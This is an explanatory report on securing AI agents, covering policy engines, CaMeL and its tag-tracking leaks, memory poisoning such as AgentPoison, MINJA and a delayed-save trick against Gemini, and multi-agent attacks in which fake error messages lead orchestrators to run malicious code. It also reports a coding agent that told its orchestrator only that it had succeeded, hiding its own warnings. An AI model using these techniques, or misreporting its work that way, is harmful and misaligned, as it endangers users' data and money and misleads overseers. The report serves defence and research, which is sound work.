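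AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (June 2026) describes two flaws in the software behind Amazon Q's plugins for code editors. The first let a plugin automatically run commands in a project's configuration files when a programmer opened the project, without any command from the model. An attacker only had to publish a malicious project and get someone to open it. The editor asked whether the programmer trusted the project, but programmers routinely open other people's code to read it, and they may not realise that agreeing lets it run commands. The second flaw was that a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) inside the project could lead to a file outside the folder the user had agreed to trust. AWS fixed both flaws and offered no workaround for people who could not update.

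The standard protection against unchecked code is a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the files and network access that the task requires. A coding agent might work in a temporary virtual machine that contains a copy of the project, has no stored passwords and can contact only a few approved addresses. If the agent ran a command to delete every file, the original project would remain intact.

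A sandbox protects less when the agent's job is to change something outside it. An agent that manages cloud servers needs credentials for those servers, and it can misuse them from inside a sandbox as easily as from outside. Code written in a sandbox also eventually runs outside it, when someone installs the finished program on a machine with real data.

### Fixed rules for each call

Rittenhouse, who oversees several security products at AWS, and Johnson, a fellow at the security training organisation SANS Institute, have written guidance for companies that run or are building agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports their main principle, that the model is never the security control. The system must make any forbidden action impossible, or at least block it when the model attempts it.

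Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend that an agent retrieve data using the permissions of the person it is serving. Suppose a company's assistant answers questions from a personnel database. The developer could write in its standing instructions that only managers may see salaries, but an employee might get the model to ignore them. If the assistant searches the database with the employee's own permissions, salaries the employee may not see never enter the model's context.

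Limiting an agent to its user's permissions protects the company from its own users and stops one employee's agent from leaking another's files, but it doesn't protect a user from an outsider. The employee in the EchoLeak attack was entitled to read everything that Copilot could have leaked, and the owner of the private GitHub repositories was entitled to read them.

For what an agent does, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend a policy engine that checks every tool call and refuses any call that no rule allows. They consider this default-deny rule the most important design pattern for agent security, Help Net Security reports, and suggest two existing policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. AWS developed Cedar, but the advice would be the same with any engine. For Dana's assistant the rules might be:

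```
allow search_inbox
allow pay_invoice if account is in supplier_register
                  and amount is at most £1,000
ask Dana about any other pay_invoice
refuse everything else
```

The assistant must not be able to edit the supplier register. If a fraudster persuades the model to use a new account number, the call fails the second rule and Dana gets a question. The policy engine never reads the email, so a more convincing one would make no difference. A fake invoice with Corner Print's real account number would still go through, but Corner Print would receive the money and the fraudster would gain nothing.

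Rules like these are easy to write for an assistant with two tools and one job. They are harder to write for an agent that does many jobs, because a rule loose enough for all of them will allow calls that make no sense for the current one. Progent, a defence published in 2025, narrows the rules to the current request and updates them as the agent works.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Progent and nine other defences against an attacker that revised its text knowing only whether earlier versions had worked. With OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini and no defence, 52.4 percent of attacks succeeded on three sets of tasks from *AgentDojo*. PIGuard, the detector that did best in Nasr and colleagues' tests, reduced this to 28.0 percent, and Progent reduced it to 7.7 percent. Progent lowered the agent's success on ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points across the models they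 tested, whereas PIGuard made it fail a quarter to a half of them because it removed harmless text the agent needed.

The attacker had only six rounds of revision, far fewer than a determined person would use, so these rates are not worst cases. The comparison between the defences is more useful than the rates themselves. An attacker can keep rewording an attack until a detector fails to recognise it, but under Progent rewording helps only if it leads the agent to make a call that the rules allow.

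How much the user leaves open also greatly affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups. In the first, the request contained every detail, such as a change of address with the new address written out. In the second, the user named the action but left details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. In the third, the user asked the agent to do whatever a document required, such as every task on an online to-do list. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases in the third group, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent in the other two.

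A to-do list is supposed to contain instructions, so an attacker can add an item to it. Three defences, including Progent and DRIFT, kept attack success at or below 11 percent in every group. On many of the to-do-list tasks, Progent and DRIFT did so by allowing only read-only tools, which makes the agent safe but unable to carry out the list.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Writing detailed rules takes work, so security specialists have proposed simpler tests that designers or users can apply to a whole agent. The best known is Willison's lethal trifecta, which consists of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. Willison advises anyone who combines tools from different makers to avoid having all three. He argues that companies can usually close a leak in their own products, but no company can do so for a combination that a user assembled. MCP encourages such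 combinations, though GitHub's MCP server contained all three elements on its own.

This advice is too strict for many agents. An email assistant has to read private messages, receive text from strangers and send replies, so it can't follow the advice and still do its job. The advice can also be too lax, because Willison's warning is about stolen data. An attacker who wants Dana's assistant to pay a false invoice or delete her files doesn't need to learn anything private.

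Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders. It could work in a test environment without real data. It could also read everything but send a new message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Most users would presumably want the third version.

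The properties may also change during a session. An agent could start by searching the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. An attacker's text may still be in the context, but the agent can no longer send the data anywhere, as long as the switch cannot be reversed.

Meta admits that some useful agents do not fit the Rule of Two, such as one that runs in the background when nobody is available to approve its actions. Dana's assistant doesn't fit either, because it reads strangers' emails, has access to her bank account and makes payments. Under the rule, she must approve each payment or the developer must find a reliable way to check it.

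In other cases an agent can satisfy the rule and still do harm. An agent that reads web pages and posts messages but holds no private data has only two of the properties, yet an attacker could use it to send spam. An agent that reads messages only from trusted senders is exposed if someone takes over one of their accounts or if one of them forwards a malicious message. In EchoLeak, a service on Microsoft's list of approved sites passed data to the attacker, and a list of trusted recipients can fail in the same way. Meta says the rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misleading answers, and recommends using it in addition to least privilege.

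### CaMeL

Both tests check whether an agent could ever combine dangerous abilities. They would be less restrictive if software could detect whether untrusted text had influenced each tool call. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") is a design that attempts this. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind.

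CaMeL builds on an idea Willison published in 2023, which he recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model plans the work and has access to the tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. In CaMeL the privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Dana's request to pay this month's invoice from Corner Print, the program might look like this:

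```
email = search_inbox("Corner Print invoice")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the account number and the amount", email)
pay_invoice("Corner Print", invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The plan exists before any email is opened. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the plan line by line. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an account number and an amount in a fixed format. The interpreter stores both values without passing them to the privileged model.

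Suppose the email also contains instructions to forward Dana's client list to a stranger. The instructions may mislead the quarantined model, but it cannot call a tool. The plan has no line that sends an email, and the attacker cannot add one. If the plan contains a choice, such as paying only when the amount is under £500, the email can affect which option the interpreter takes, but both options come from the plan.

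The fraudster can still put a false account number in the email. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness in Willison's original pattern, which stops an attacker from changing which tools run but not the data passed to them. CaMeL therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). When the program computes one value from another, the new value keeps the old one's tags. The name "Corner Print" counts as trusted because it comes from Dana's request, while the account number is untrusted because it comes from an email.

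Before each tool call, a policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. The tags record where each argument came from, which an ordinary tool call does not. A policy for `pay_invoice` could require the account number to come from Dana or her supplier register. It would then deny the call in the plan, and the software could ask Dana about it.

Tags that record who may read a piece of data protect against leaks. In the GitHub example, the contents of the private repositories would be tagged as readable only by the owner and collaborators. Anyone can read a public pull request, so a policy could block pull requests that include those contents while still allowing harmless ones, a distinction the one-repository rule cannot make.

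CaMeL can also improve privacy. The quarantined model's task is simpler than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the larger model would then never see the user's emails.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Debenedetti and colleagues, quoted by Willison, say that CaMeL "effectively solves" *AgentDojo*. Other researchers have since confirmed that it stops most attacks in such tests. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of the ten defences they tested. They explain that rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker as long as the policies are right, because CaMeL doesn't depend on recognising the injection.

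In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the tools in *AgentDojo* among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on them with each of five models. The average success rate was 12.9 percent without a defence and 0.2 percent when every agent used CaMeL. Most of the reduction came from two older models. On GPT-4.1 the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent, while on GPT-5.5 none of the benchmark's attacks worked even without CaMeL. Stronger attacks might show clearer differences among the newer models.

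CaMeL also reduces the number of ordinary tasks that agents complete. Ma and colleagues found that this loss was larger with CaMeL than with any other defence on four of their five models. Some of these researchers had designed a competing defence, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but Peters-Gill and colleagues report the same problem. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, they measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Hostility to CaMeL is unlikely to explain this result, because one of the researchers, Shumailov, helped to design it.

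Most of the failures came from planning before seeing any data. If an ordinary agent opens an email and finds that the invoice is in a second email, it can look for that one too. A CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model included that step in the program. The privileged model also needs each tool's output format in advance, so developers must document every tool more fully. Stronger models write more complete plans, which probably explains why they lose less, but even they can't plan for the tasks on a to-do list they haven't read.

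These losses occurred with the policies switched off, so the fixed plan alone caused them. Policies add further losses. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halved the share of tasks CaMeL completed in *AgentDojo*'s banking section. One of those tasks is to pay a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. A policy that treats account numbers from files as untrusted will block this payment, even though the user asked for it. With every new supplier, Dana would likewise have to either approve each payment herself or relax the policy and take the risk.

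Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this, and the risk that users who are asked too often will approve everything. Willison welcomes CaMeL as the first credible defence he has seen, but he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### Criticisms and later designs

CaMeL's protection is only as good as its tracking of tags, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in it. One involves a value that changes, or fails to change, because of a secret. Their example works roughly as follows, where `balance` is secret:

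```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

When the balance is above the threshold, the third line sets `tmp` to false and the interpreter tags it as secret. Because `tmp` is false, the program skips the assignment in the fourth line. CaMeL updates tags only when an assignment runs, so `rich` stays true with no secret tag, and the policy allows the email. When the balance is below the threshold, `rich` becomes false and the program sends nothing. The outsider can therefore tell which side of the threshold the balance is on by whether the email arrives.

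The other gap is that the software around the interpreter reruns a program after the policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret. Each attempt then reveals very little, but unlimited retries can reveal the whole secret bit by bit.

Both problems are real but harder to exploit than they may sound. An outsider cannot write CaMeL's plan, so the attack works only if the plan happens to have the right structure. More fundamentally, nobody has proved that the tracking is complete, and Debenedetti and colleagues call formal proof an important next step.

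Garby and colleagues offer an alternative with such a proof. They designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and verified with proof-checking software that the labels capture every flow of information, except what an observer can learn from a program's failure to finish. An agent they built in this language, Randori, completed about as many banking tasks with its own checks on as CaMeL did without its policies. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. If Randori does as well on other kinds of task, much of the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL's policies may be avoidable, but the banking tasks are a narrow test, and the designers ran it themselves.

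Other researchers have tried to limit the drawbacks by tracking less. ROPE, which some of Ma's group designed, allows a sensitive argument only if its value can be traced to the user. In Ma and colleagues' own tests, it lowered success on ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points and kept attack success at or below 11 percent in all three groups of tasks. *CaMeLoT* keeps CaMeL's structure and adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. For example, a rule could forbid posting publicly after reading private data.

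All of these designs protect the agent's actions better than its answers. The marketing email in Dziemian and colleagues' competition hid a deadline. CaMeL would prevent the agent from marking the deadline message as read, because the plan contains no such step. But the quarantined model writes the summary after reading the marketing email, and it can still leave the deadline out. The policy would not block this omission, because it involves no improper tool call.

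CaMeL also treats the request it plans from as trustworthy. With a single agent, that request comes from the user. When one agent delegates to another, the request may contain text that the first agent took from an email or a database, and the second agent's privileged model treats that text as a genuine instruction. Every attack that got past CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests worked this way. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, passes such text through a separate channel that the privileged model can't read. It stopped the remaining attacks but reduced the completion rate on ordinary tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

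## False entries in an agent's memory

Memory poisoning means placing false or malicious content in what an agent stores and later reads back. An ordinary injection has to be in the context each time it works, but a poisoned memory has to be stored only once. CaMeL's tags no longer help if Dana's assistant saves an account number in a note without its tags.

### How agents store and recall text

A model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the agent's software has to save text and put it back into the context later.

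When a conversation ends or outgrows the context window, many agents have the model summarize it and then save the summary. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that the prompts for this step typically do not tell the model to separate what the user said from what came from a web page. Repeating a claim across several sources makes it look important, so the model is more likely to include it in the summary.

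Agents also write long-term notes when the user asks them to remember something or when the developer has instructed them to save whatever seems useful. Some agents write a procedure based on a finished job and follow it the next time a similar job comes up.

A large store needs a search. Software called an embedding model turns each entry into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the user's request and returns the few entries that are closest to it, usually by this measure, where *q* and *m* are the lists for the request and the memory:

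```
similarity = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)
```

The measure reflects what an entry is about, not whether it is true or who wrote it, so a false note about Corner Print's bank account ranks as high as a true one.

### From a stored sentence to a later action

Suppose the false email about Corner Print's new bank arrives in March. Dana asks her assistant only to summarise her inbox, but it also saves the new account number in a note. In April, she asks it to pay Corner Print. The software retrieves the note, and the model treats the account number on the invoice as out of date and writes a `pay_invoice` call with the fraudster's number.

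The April session contains Dana's request, a genuine invoice and a note in the assistant's own words. A filter on incoming email would not catch the attack in April, because the fraudster's email arrived a month earlier. Dana sees an ordinary payment, and to discover the attack she would have to trace the number back to a session in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

An attack through a false memory entry works only if the agent stores the entry, retrieves it for the right request and then acts on it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured each step in five memory systems. They combined tasks from *AgentDojo* into 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, planted one poisoned tool result in the first session of each, and had an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary work. They then repeated the test with poisoned text that another model had refined against each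 memory system.

| Memory system | Stored the poison | Retrieved it in later tasks | Acted on it in later tasks | Acted on it, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Mem0 extracts separate facts from each session and sometimes drops the poisoned text. Graphiti stores nearly everything, but its search returns short facts about relationships, which often omit that text. Neither system works this way for security reasons. Even when the agent retrieved the unrefined poisoned text, it acted on it at most about a quarter of the time. With Letta, refining the text raised that share from 24 to 64 percent.

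A fuller memory makes the attack harder because the poison has to compete with other entries. In longer sequences of different kinds of tasks, Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory. The poison then affected no later tasks in Letta and only 5 percent of them in Memora. However, 45 percent of the Memora sequences contained at least one affected task, and a single one is enough to cause harm if it is a payment.

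### An attacker who can write to the store

The earliest of these attacks assumed that the attacker could add entries directly, for instance because the agent draws on pages that anyone can edit. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested this on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. They searched for a short trigger phrase that moves the embedding of any request containing it far from those of normal requests. The poisoned entries contain the same phrase, so only requests with the trigger retrieve them.

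When fewer than one in a thousand memory entries were poisoned, the search returned malicious entries 82 percent of the time, and the attack worked from start to finish 63 percent of the time. The average success rate in the paper's abstract is above 80 percent, but 63 percent better describes the harm an attacker could expect. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1 percent, so routine testing would probably miss the attack. The attack's main weakness is that the trigger has to appear in the victim's request, and an attacker who can arrange that already has a lot of influence.

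In 2026, researchers at the networking company Cisco disclosed an attack that needed no trigger. The coding agent Claude Code keeps notes in files named `MEMORY.md`, and the version they tested loaded the first 200 lines into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first. The researchers had a user ask the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted repository. Claude offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed. One package's installation script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. The script also changed a setting so that attacker-controlled text entered the context before every prompt, and ensured that the memory feature would switch back on if the user had disabled it.

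When the researchers then asked where to store a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it in the shared source code and gave no warning. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post by one of the Cisco researchers, calls the vulnerability MemoryTrap.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gives a poisoned note less authority but does not prevent a script from writing one. Anthropic told Cisco that it regards scripts running under the user's account as trusted and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. That boundary is reasonable, since such a script could also have stolen the key. But bad advice from a trusted assistant is harder to notice than malware, and the user did not agree to let the package rewrite the agent's memory by installing it.

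Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes the case as evidence that one poisoned entry can reach other users. Cisco's own account shows a poisoned entry persisting across projects and sessions on one machine, and mentions insecure practices spreading to teammates only as something an attacker could achieve.

### An attacker who only talks to the agent

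Some agents keep one memory for all their users, so that each can benefit from what the agent did for the others. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that any user can poison this shared memory through conversation alone. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that store each request with the reasoning that followed and use similar past cases as examples.

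In the medical example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's prescriptions. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now saved under B. The agent accepts the explanation in its reasoning and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the explanation each time, and the earlier records lead the agent to the same conclusion. The memory ends up with several records in which an ordinary question about A, without the explanation, leads to B's data. When someone else asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and follows their example.

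Across agents for online shopping, medical records and general questions, the attacker got malicious records into memory 98.2 percent of the time, and the agent later reproduced the false reasoning in 76.8 percent of cases on average. The agents relied on user feedback to decide which records to keep, which offers little protection here because the attacker is the user giving it.

The attack depends on a shared memory, but separate memories would not make the underlying technique harmless. Zang, Wang and colleagues adapted MINJA's method to text that an agent reads in outside documents, and the adapted attack succeeded 48.2 percent of the time (*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, 2026).

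### A document that makes the agent write the note

The fraudster emails Dana, and her assistant reads the email and writes the false note into its own memory. The fraudster has no access to that memory and never talks to the assistant.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes an attack that planted false entries in the memory of Gemini, Google's assistant, which saves facts about its user between sessions. The author reported it to Google in December 2024. Gemini generally avoids using sensitive tools while it processes untrusted material, and these seemed to include the memory tool. The author therefore wrote a document with hidden instructions that delayed the save. When he asked Gemini to summarise the document, the summary included an instruction to store certain facts if the user gave a common reply such as "yes", and it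 ended with a question that invited that reply. Once the user answered, Gemini treated the save as the user's own request and recorded, among other things, that he was 102 years old.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Gemini also shows a notice with a link whenever it saves a memory, so an attentive user could have caught the false entry. The low rating is easier to defend when a false memory makes an assistant get someone's age wrong than when it affects an agent that pays invoices.

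In 2026, Dash and colleagues tested the same trick on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. It was one of six kinds of attack in a benchmark of 3,240 cases. OpenClaw stored the attacker's instruction in 68 percent of cases and HERMES in 76 percent. In a later session, OpenClaw acted on 14 percent of the stored instructions and HERMES on 93 percent, so the complete attack worked about 9 percent of the time on OpenClaw and 70 percent on HERMES. HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. The rates may differ in other settings, because both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and in some cases the researchers pasted the attacker's text into the prompt instead of letting the agent fetch it.

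Zang and colleagues achieved higher success rates with refined text. They attacked 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, each with 1,000 harmless entries already in memory, including the correct answers to the test questions. The agent read the poisoned text once, among three results from a tool. On average, the attack worked 73.4 percent of the time, while unpoisoned agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35 percent of cases. The attack still worked 58 to 64 percent of the time when the researchers had not used the target's framework, memory system or models to refine the text.

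These figures are much higher than those in *MemoryDojo*, probably in part because Zang and colleagues asked questions on the subject the attacker had chosen, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many that had little to do with the poison.

### Why a plausible false fact passes a filter

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes defences against memory poisoning as an emerging area with little dedicated work. Many operators will therefore start by using their existing prompt-injection detectors to check text before the agent stores it.

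Dash and colleagues tested four such detectors. The best, PromptArmor, checks with a large language model. It caught 84 percent of attacks with recognisable signs, such as an order to remember something, but only 43 percent of those without them. PIGuard caught 52 percent and 18 percent respectively. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of attacks without recognisable signs to 47 percent, but its detection of those with them fell to 48 percent and false alarms rose from 0.3 to 5.3 percent.

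One of their examples is a network guide which states that staff normally re-enter their password at a certain web address to stay connected. The statement gives the agent no order, and a genuine guide could contain the same sentence with a different address. It is harmful because of who owns the address, which the wording does not reveal. "Corner Print's account number is now 40118876" is the same kind of statement. Neither contains an instruction for a detector to find, and more training on wording would not enable the detector to determine who owns the address or the account.

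Validation can still work if software checks the entry against a source that the attacker cannot change, such as Dana's supplier register. Where no such source exists, the developer can restrict what the agent may store. OpenClaw, which is more selective than HERMES, stored 8 percent of the plausible false facts, while HERMES stored 65 percent. The agents also differ in other ways, so selectivity may not explain the whole difference. An agent that stores less will also lose more of what its user wanted it to remember.

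### Labels, separation, expiry and rollback

Zang and colleagues also tested their attack against eight defences in four settings. The attacker did not know which defence was in place, so an adaptive attack could do better.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 67–73% |
| Detector built to find memory manipulation | 51–57% |
| Labels marking entries from tools as untrusted | 51–56% |
| Lower ranking for old entries, after 100 more sessions | 49–66% |
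| Detecting and reconciling contradictory entries | 41–48% |

The labels barely changed what the agents retrieved. They only gave the model a reason to discount an entry, and it often used the entry anyway. A label would protect Dana better if fixed rules enforced it, as CaMeL's policies enforce its tags. Every summary and rewrite would have to keep the label. The label would also have to record where the content came from, not who triggered the save, because in the Gemini case the user's own "yes" triggered it.

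Reconciling contradictions worked best, partly because the correct answers were already in memory. If Dana's assistant already has Corner Print's old account number, a new one conflicts with it. Suppliers do change banks, so the software can't determine which number is right, but it can ask her. If the supplier were new, there would be no earlier entry to contradict.

Keeping each user's memory separate stops one user from poisoning another's through conversation, unless the attacker takes over the victim's account, as Dong and colleagues note. It does not help against a malicious document, because the victim's own agent writes the false entry.

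Expiry limits how long a false entry can do harm. Ranking old entries lower helped more when newer entries covered the same subject and so matched the same searches. Deleting old entries would be more effective, but an attack may succeed before the false entry is deleted, and Dana wants her assistant to keep entries such as a supplier's account number. Yang and colleagues found that the influence of false entries faded over time in four of their five systems. In Letta, they still affected about 15 percent of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta keeps some core notes in the context permanently.

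Rollback restores the memory to an earlier state, but the operator has to know when the false entry arrived and loses every genuine note written since. Deleting only the false entry avoids that loss but may leave copies. When an agent acts on a poisoned entry, it may store a record of what it did, and that record can contain the poison too. With the refined text, the agent retrieved such copies in 37 to 63 percent of the later tasks where poison turned up, depending on the memory system. The copies are also newer than the original, so an expiry rule would remove them later.

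In the Claude Code case, restoring the memory files would have left the altered settings in place. A rollback also cannot recover money the bank has already sent, so Dana still needs a policy engine that checks each payment against her supplier register.

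## Messages passed between agents

An agent's saved notes carry text from one session to later ones. In a system with several agents, messages also carry text from one agent to another, and the recipient may have tools the sender lacks. Suppose Dana replaces her assistant with three agents. A coordinator takes her requests, an inbox agent searches her email, and a payments agent can pay invoices from the studio's bank account.

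Splitting the work among three agents looks safer than using a single assistant, because the agent that reads strangers' emails cannot move money. A fraudster who misleads the inbox agent also needs the other two agents to act on what it reports. The protection this gives Dana depends on how readily the agents act on one another's messages.

### Who writes to whom

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes two common arrangements. In a round robin, agents take turns in an order the developer fixed in advance. A central orchestrator, such as Dana's coordinator, is an agent that reads each report from the other agents and decides which one to call next. Some orchestrators also keep a written list of tasks and progress.

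Other systems have no coordinator. Agents may form a chain, in which each passes its work to the next, or a group of peers that discuss a problem before an answer is chosen. They may also share a message board, where any agent can post or read, so the author of a post doesn't know which agents will act on it. Agents that belong to different companies can exchange messages through a standard such as A2A.

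In all of these arrangements, the recipient receives a message as text in its context window. The software may add the sender's name and part of the earlier conversation, but the recipient usually doesn't see everything the sender read before writing. If the inbox agent reports that Corner Print's account number is 40118876, the payments agent cannot tell whether that number came from a genuine invoice, a fraudster's email or a mistake by the inbox agent.

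Triedman and colleagues distinguish the content that agents produce from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses metadata to choose the next step, so a false error message can change which agent runs next even if all the content is correct.

An attacker can forge a message between agents or alter one in transit. An attacker can also mislead an agent into sending a harmful message of its own, or write an instruction that makes each recipient pass it on.

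### Forged and altered messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin et al., 2025) tests an attacker who can read and replace the messages sent to one agent, but who controls none of the agents and does not know how they are connected. A separate language model writes the replacement messages and revises them as the conversation goes on.

The agents ran GPT-4o in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the system refuse every request. In another, the attacker wanted a particular wrong output. On multiple-choice questions, for example, the system had to move its answer four letters along the alphabet, which turns B into F. The results for biology questions in AutoGen were:

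| Arrangement | Attacker's wrong answer | Refusal to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Tree, with pairs of agents reporting to two others | 40.7% | 93.7% |
| Three peers who all talk to one another | 43.9% | 94.9% |
| Four agents with random connections | 51.5% | 89.2% |

A chain is weak because an altered message affects every agent after it, and no agent sends a correction back. Peers in a discussion can challenge a strange answer, but they did much less to prevent a refusal, probably because a group is easier to persuade not to answer than to accept a visibly wrong answer. Discussion also helped less when the attack came late. When He and colleagues altered the messages to the last of three peers to speak instead of the second, the attack's success rate at changing answers rose from 43.9 to 95.3 percent.

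On programming tasks, the attacker tried to add a function that scanned the names of the user's files, and succeeded between 73 and 99 percent of the time across all arrangements and both frameworks. The program still did what the user had asked, so the other agents had little reason to reject it.

The attacker in these tests needs access to messages in transit. Getting that access is realistic when agents run on different companies' servers and communicate over a poorly protected connection. It is much harder when all the agents run inside one program, as Dana's agents might.

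### What signing and encryption secure

Network engineers have long had ways to stop such an attacker. Authentication establishes which machine or program is at the other end of a connection. To sign a message, the sender's software uses a private key to compute a code from the text, and the recipient's software checks the code with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes even one digit of an account number on the way. Encryption keeps anyone without the right key from reading the message.

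An attacker could still record a signed payment request and send it again. The sender's software should include a unique number or an expiry time in each message so that the recipient can refuse repeats. An attacker who controls the network can also block messages. But with these protections, the attacker in He and colleagues' tests would have to steal a key or take over a machine to rewrite the messages an agent receives.

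Signing messages does not protect Dana if the inbox agent repeats a false claim from a fraudster's email. The agent reports that Corner Print has moved to account 40118876, and its software signs the report like any other. The signature is valid because the inbox agent sent that text and nobody altered it, but it is not evidence that the account number is right. A developer who lets the payments agent accept any message with a valid signature makes the fraud easier.

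Signatures are still useful for enforcing fixed rules. A policy engine could refuse any payment request that does not come from the coordinator, and signatures would prevent other agents from getting around this rule by writing "from the coordinator" at the top of a message. Signed messages also help an operator trace a bad payment to the agent that first reported the number. But the rule alone would not stop the payment, because the coordinator might read the inbox agent's report and then send a properly signed request with the fraudster's number.

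### Genuine messages from misled agents

Triedman and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three frameworks for building multi-agent systems. A user asks the system to look at a file or web page. The file contains a fake error message saying that the file must be run before it can be read. The file-reading agent passes this text to the orchestrator as its result. To finish the user's task, the orchestrator asks another agent to run the file, whose code gives the attacker control of the computer.

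The file-reading agent accurately reported what was in the file and may not have followed a malicious instruction, but its report made the attacker's words look like a technical problem the agent had run into. Triedman and colleagues describe the agent as a confused deputy that launders the attacker's request.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, repeating each version of the attack ten times. When the attack began on a web page, they report average success rates of 45 to 64 percent, depending on the orchestrator. These averages are approximate, since the paper's figures for each model imply higher ones in several cases. Older injection texts, which openly told the system to run malicious code, succeeded at most 1 percent of the time.

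The difference was clearest with GPT-4o. Systems using it never ran the malicious code when the user asked them to directly, but they ran it in 58 to 90 percent of attempts when the request arrived as an error on a web page. A developer who tested only whether the model refuses harmful requests would have thought these systems safe.

Agents also failed to pass on safety warnings. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported to the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

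Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, examined whether models treat a request differently when another agent makes it. They tried to get 18 models to install malware on a test machine. When the user typed the command, 17 models ran it at least once. When the command was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, 15 ran it. When one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent that could use the computer's terminal, all 18 ran it.

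The paper's abstract emphasises models that resist a command from a user or a document but obey it from another agent. Only Llama 4 refused the user but obeyed the agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document but obeyed the user. Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if any one of up to 18 attempts worked, so the counts don't show how much more often a model obeys an agent than a person.

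The comparison also changed more than the sender. The user's message and the document added pressure to the command, such as demands to act at once without asking for confirmation. The first agent passed on only the command, which may have looked less suspicious. The experiment therefore shows that passing a request through one agent can remove the signs that would have led the next to refuse. Because of this difference, and because the second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one sent, the experiment doesn't establish that agents place special trust in other agents.

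### Messages that make each recipient pass them on

An attacker who can reach only the inbox agent may want to influence every agent in the system. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) presents instructions written so that each agent would follow them and copy them into its output, passing them to the next agent. The paper compares this to a computer virus, although the text spreads only if each model repeats it.

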